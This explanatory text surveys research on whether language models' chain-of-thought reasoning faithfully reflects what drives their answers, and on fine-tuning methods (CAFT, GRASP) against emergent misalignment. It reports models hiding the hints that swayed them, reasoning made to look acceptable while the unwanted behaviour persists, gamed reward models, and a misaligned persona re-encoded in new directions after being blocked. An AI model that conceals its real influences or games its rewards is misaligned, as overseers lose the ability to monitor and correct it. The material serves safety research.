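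Correct steps help in mathematics because a language model writes one piece of text at a time, using everything it has written so far as input for the next. To multiply 17 by 24, a model might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add the two. If someone changes 340 to 350 and the model continues from there, it will probably answer 418 instead of 408. The model can use the written steps as working memory for a calculation it might get wrong if it answered directly.

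A developer can measure how much a step helps without asking anyone to approve it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method that has a model complete the solution $N$ times from the end of step $t$ and counts how often it reaches the known answer $a^*$:

$$s_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_i = a^*]$$

Here $a_i$ is the answer of the $i$th completion, and the bracket is 1 when the two answers match. If nine of ten completions succeed after the second step but only two of ten after the third, the third step probably contains a mistake. This score measures the step's effect on the answer, whereas comparing the step with approved text measures its plausibility. However, a true step gets a low score if it doesn't lead toward the answer, and the score can be high for a false step that the model usually corrects later.

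Training against a reward model has the same basic weakness as an explanation loss, because it optimises a measure of good reasoning that can differ from good reasoning itself. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a reward model that scores reasoning steps is itself learned, so it can be gamed and is hard to inspect. The paper proposes replacing it with programmatic checks wherever a program can verify the step.

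Training on written reasoning also differs from using an explanation loss because a written step can influence the answer, whereas an attribution map has no influence on the prediction. Training a model to write better steps can therefore improve its answers directly. Whether it does depends on how much the model uses the text.

### Tests of whether the model uses its reasoning

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four tests from earlier research by Lanham and colleagues:

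- Ask for the answer without any reasoning. If it is the same, the reasoning may have been unnecessary.
- Insert a mistake into the reasoning. If the model uses the text, the answer should often change.
- Rephrase the reasoning without changing its meaning. The answer should stay the same.
- Replace the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer survives, the model didn't need the content.

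These tests resemble erasing high-scoring words to check an attribution map. The results varied between models and tasks. How much a step influences the answer can also vary within one chain of thought. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study that corrupted individual steps and found that they stopped influencing the answer after 70–85% of the chain.

Other tests check whether the text mentions something known to have changed the answer. Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that they found the hint mentioned in 25% of the answers it influenced for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, and extends the test to 12 models with publicly available weights.

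Young used 498 questions, 300 from a broad academic test and 198 from a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for 41,832 runs in all. For each question, all the hints pointed to the same randomly chosen wrong answer, and a hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer. One hint only moved the wrong answer to the top of the options. Young left it out of the main analysis because it rarely worked and added no text for the reasoning to mention. The other five changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of those in which they appeared.

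Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. It did in 69.7% of the influenced runs, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A second classifier, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to three other language models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

| Hint | Influenced runs | Acknowledged, Sonnet judge (%) | Acknowledged, second classifier (%) |
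|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Tags in the question give this answer | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The gap for the professor hint probably arises because the two classifiers apply different standards. The phrase search counts any mention of the professor's belief, while the Sonnet judge was asked whether the reasoning depended on it. Reasoning that mentions the professor but argues for the answer on other grounds could pass the first test and fail the second. The classifiers also give different results for which hint models acknowledge least, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. By either measure, though, the reasoning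 for many influenced answers did not acknowledge the hint's influence.

Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, almost double the 39% from 2025. He attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement, so the higher figure is not good evidence that reasoning has become more faithful. The number of parameters a model uses for each token explained only about 7% of the variation between models.

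A rough keyword count found mentions of the hints in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the gap may simply reflect that final answers normally leave out much of the reasoning.

Hints, like the gray squares in Decoy MNIST, are influences that the experimenter planted. A model that mentions every hint may still leave out other influences on its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without hints. One sign was that a model gave the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and justified it differently each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

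### Training the text to match the behaviour

*Position* proposes training a model so that its answers change in the way its chain of thought implies, which doesn't require approved reasoning. To measure this, a researcher changes the factors in the prompt that the chain of thought presents as decisive and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. For example, if the reasoning for the Friday review presents "great movie" as decisive, the answer should change when that phrase is replaced with "dull movie" and stay the same when "Friday" is replaced with "Tuesday".

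This objective rewards faithfulness instead of plausibility. A model could satisfy it by no longer using "Friday", or by continuing to use the word and writing that it does. In the second case, the model would still have the shortcut, but a reader could find it in the written reasoning. The objective covers only the changes that researchers test, so an influence missing from both the reasoning and the tests would go unnoticed.

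Optimising one measure of faithfulness does not necessarily improve the others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trained models to improve on two kinds of faithfulness measure. One involves changing the written reasoning and observing the answer, and the other involves making the model unlearn the knowledge behind a reasoning step. The two were related, but asymmetrically. Developers who train on one measure therefore need another to check the result, as with guided and independent explainers.

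### What developers let graders see

Researchers have found that rewarding a model for acceptable-looking reasoning can make its written reasoning look better without removing the unwanted behaviour. This would make the reasoning less useful for finding problems, and some developers now exclude it when calculating the reward.

OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on September 29, 2026. They state that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, and OpenAI expects to revise them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says the company tests during training and before deployment how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

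In the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic (2025) similarly writes that it continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought. However, Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function for Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

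OpenAI has also reported accidentally grading chains of thought during some of the training of its recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's evidence that this did not make the models harder to monitor, and mostly agrees with the company's analysis.

Hiding the reasoning from graders removes the direct incentive to change it, but rewarding the answer still changes the reasoning because the same weights produce both. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 study in which reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy.

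The rule also limits the use of process supervision. Grading each step can teach a model to reason more accurately, but it puts training pressure on the text that developers want to keep as evidence. This trade-off is probably easiest to accept in mathematics, where someone can check a step without trusting that it reflects the model's motives.

### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

A developer can also act on a model's internal features and leave explanations out of the training objective. Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) for this purpose in 2025. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower dataset, and CAFT blocks chosen concepts while it happens:

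1. Record the model's activations, the lists of numbers that it passes from layer to layer, and look for directions in them that may represent concepts. One version of CAFT uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation. Another uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that breaks activations into a small number of features from a large dictionary.
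2. Inspect the directions and label the ones that represent unwanted concepts.
3. During fine-tuning, remove those directions from the activations at selected layers.
4. Calculate the ordinary loss with the altered activations and update the weights.
5. After training, use the model without the removal.

For an activation $h$ and an unwanted direction $v$ of length 1, the third step replaces $h$ with

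$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

If $h = (2, 1)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $h \cdot v = 2$ and $h' = h - 2v = (0.8, -0.6)$. Moving $h$ any distance along $v$ gives the same $h'$. Changing the strength of the signal in that direction at that layer therefore can't reduce the loss, so training does not reinforce use of the concept there. An explanation loss would leave the concept available to the model and penalise a score for it.

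*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) compares CAFT with its own method on a problem called emergent misalignment. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code in 2025, it also began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues treat this as a shortcut because every training example carried traces of a malicious author, so the model could learn to imitate that persona as well as write the code. In Betley and colleagues' control experiment, the same code in an educational setting did not cause the problem.

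The table gives results for a 32-billion-parameter model. The task score is the share of insecure code in the model's completions, so a high score means the model learned what it was trained to do. Before fine-tuning, the score was 39.9%.

| Fine-tuning | Misaligned answers (%) | Task score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0 | 93.9 |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| CAFT with an SAE | 2.4 | 87.3 |
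| Labelled direction removed from gradients, one pass | 0.6 | 78.8 |
| Labelled direction removed from gradients, two passes | 3.3 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, two passes | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0 | 92.3 |

With PCA, CAFT removed seven-eighths of the misaligned answers and kept 83% of the improvement on the task. With an SAE, it removed only two-fifths. The intervention was the same in both cases, so the result depended heavily on which directions the tool found and people selected. These figures exclude incoherent answers. With those included, 59.1% of answers were misaligned after ordinary fine-tuning, but the comparison has no equivalent figure for CAFT.

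### Blocking the correlation instead of the concept

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that CAFT requires someone to know in advance which concept to look for, whereas emergent misalignment came as a surprise. They also object that removing a concept can hurt performance on the task if the model had a legitimate use for it.

Their method, GRASP, starts with an ordinary fine-tuning run and finds the strongest single pattern in how each layer's weights changed. It then discards that run and repeats the fine-tuning from the start. For a layer whose pattern has output direction $u$ and input direction $v$, it removes the matching part of each gradient $g$:

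$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g, uv^\top\rangle\, uv^\top$$

The model keeps what it had already learned about the concept, but training can't directly strengthen that pattern. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that this method finds the unwanted pattern if the pattern is nearly the same in every example, strong compared with the task, and mixed with a task that has many varied parts. On a narrow task, the strongest pattern could come from the task itself.

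GRASP eliminated misaligned answers in the insecure-code test. After two passes over the data, it scored between the two versions of CAFT on the task, and it was clearly better only after a third pass. The comparison doesn't include the number of passes CAFT used.

With the labelled version that removes a direction from gradients, misalignment fell to 0.6% after one pass but rose back to 3.3% after the second. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues say this happened because the model found new directions in which to encode the persona. If so, the block failed much as a mask does when a network switches from the masked feature to an unmarked copy.

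They also fine-tuned a small model on financial advice from Reddit, where 70% of the documents leaned politically right. The probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics rose from 0.336 to 0.473 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.459 with a version of CAFT that used GRASP's directions, and 0.397 with GRASP. But the quality of the financial advice, which another language model scored from 0 to 5, fell from 1.69 before fine-tuning to 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP.

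### Other uses of internal features in training

Blocking internal features could help simply by disturbing training, as wrong rationales did in visual question answering. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) tested this in one layer of a medical language model, using features from a sparse autoencoder. Blocking features related to artifacts in the records improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse. So the content of the features mattered, at least in that layer.

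In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) use internal features to inspect preference data before training. Each example pairs a preferred response with a rejected one, and they look for features that differ between the two. A user can then decide which differences the model should learn. This makes CAFT's labelling step easier, because their method suggests unwanted concepts that nobody had thought of. They found that training on Dolci, a widely used public dataset, made a model less resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards.

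One study compares four ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted concept. Developers can filter the data, train with a prompt that asks for the concept, strengthen the concept in the activations during training, or subtract a score for it from the reward. The prompt and the strengthened activations work for a similar reason. If the model already shows the concept during training, the reward creates less pressure to learn it permanently.

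The fourth method changes the reward $r$ for a response $y$ to

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s_u(x,y)$$

where $s_u$ measures how strongly the response shows the unwanted concept $u$. In the theory that Bhalla and colleagues use, the best policy multiplies a response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ controls how far training may move the model. Suppose two responses start out equally likely, and one earns an extra reward of 1 only because it is cheerful. With $\beta = 1$, training makes it about 2.7 times as likely as the other. Subtracting 1 for cheerfulness makes them equally likely again.

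To test the methods, Bhalla and colleagues rewrote 5% of the training responses to show a trait such as cheerfulness or overconfidence. All four methods substantially reduced the trait in an 8-billion-parameter model, though filtering individual words was less reliable for traits that spread across a whole response. Because they had planted each trait, the test does not show how often the tool would find an unknown problem.

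Subtracting a feature score from the reward has the same problem as explanation losses if the score comes from the model being trained, because the score can fall without a matching change in the responses. Bhalla and colleagues avoided relying on the score by having a judge assess the responses.
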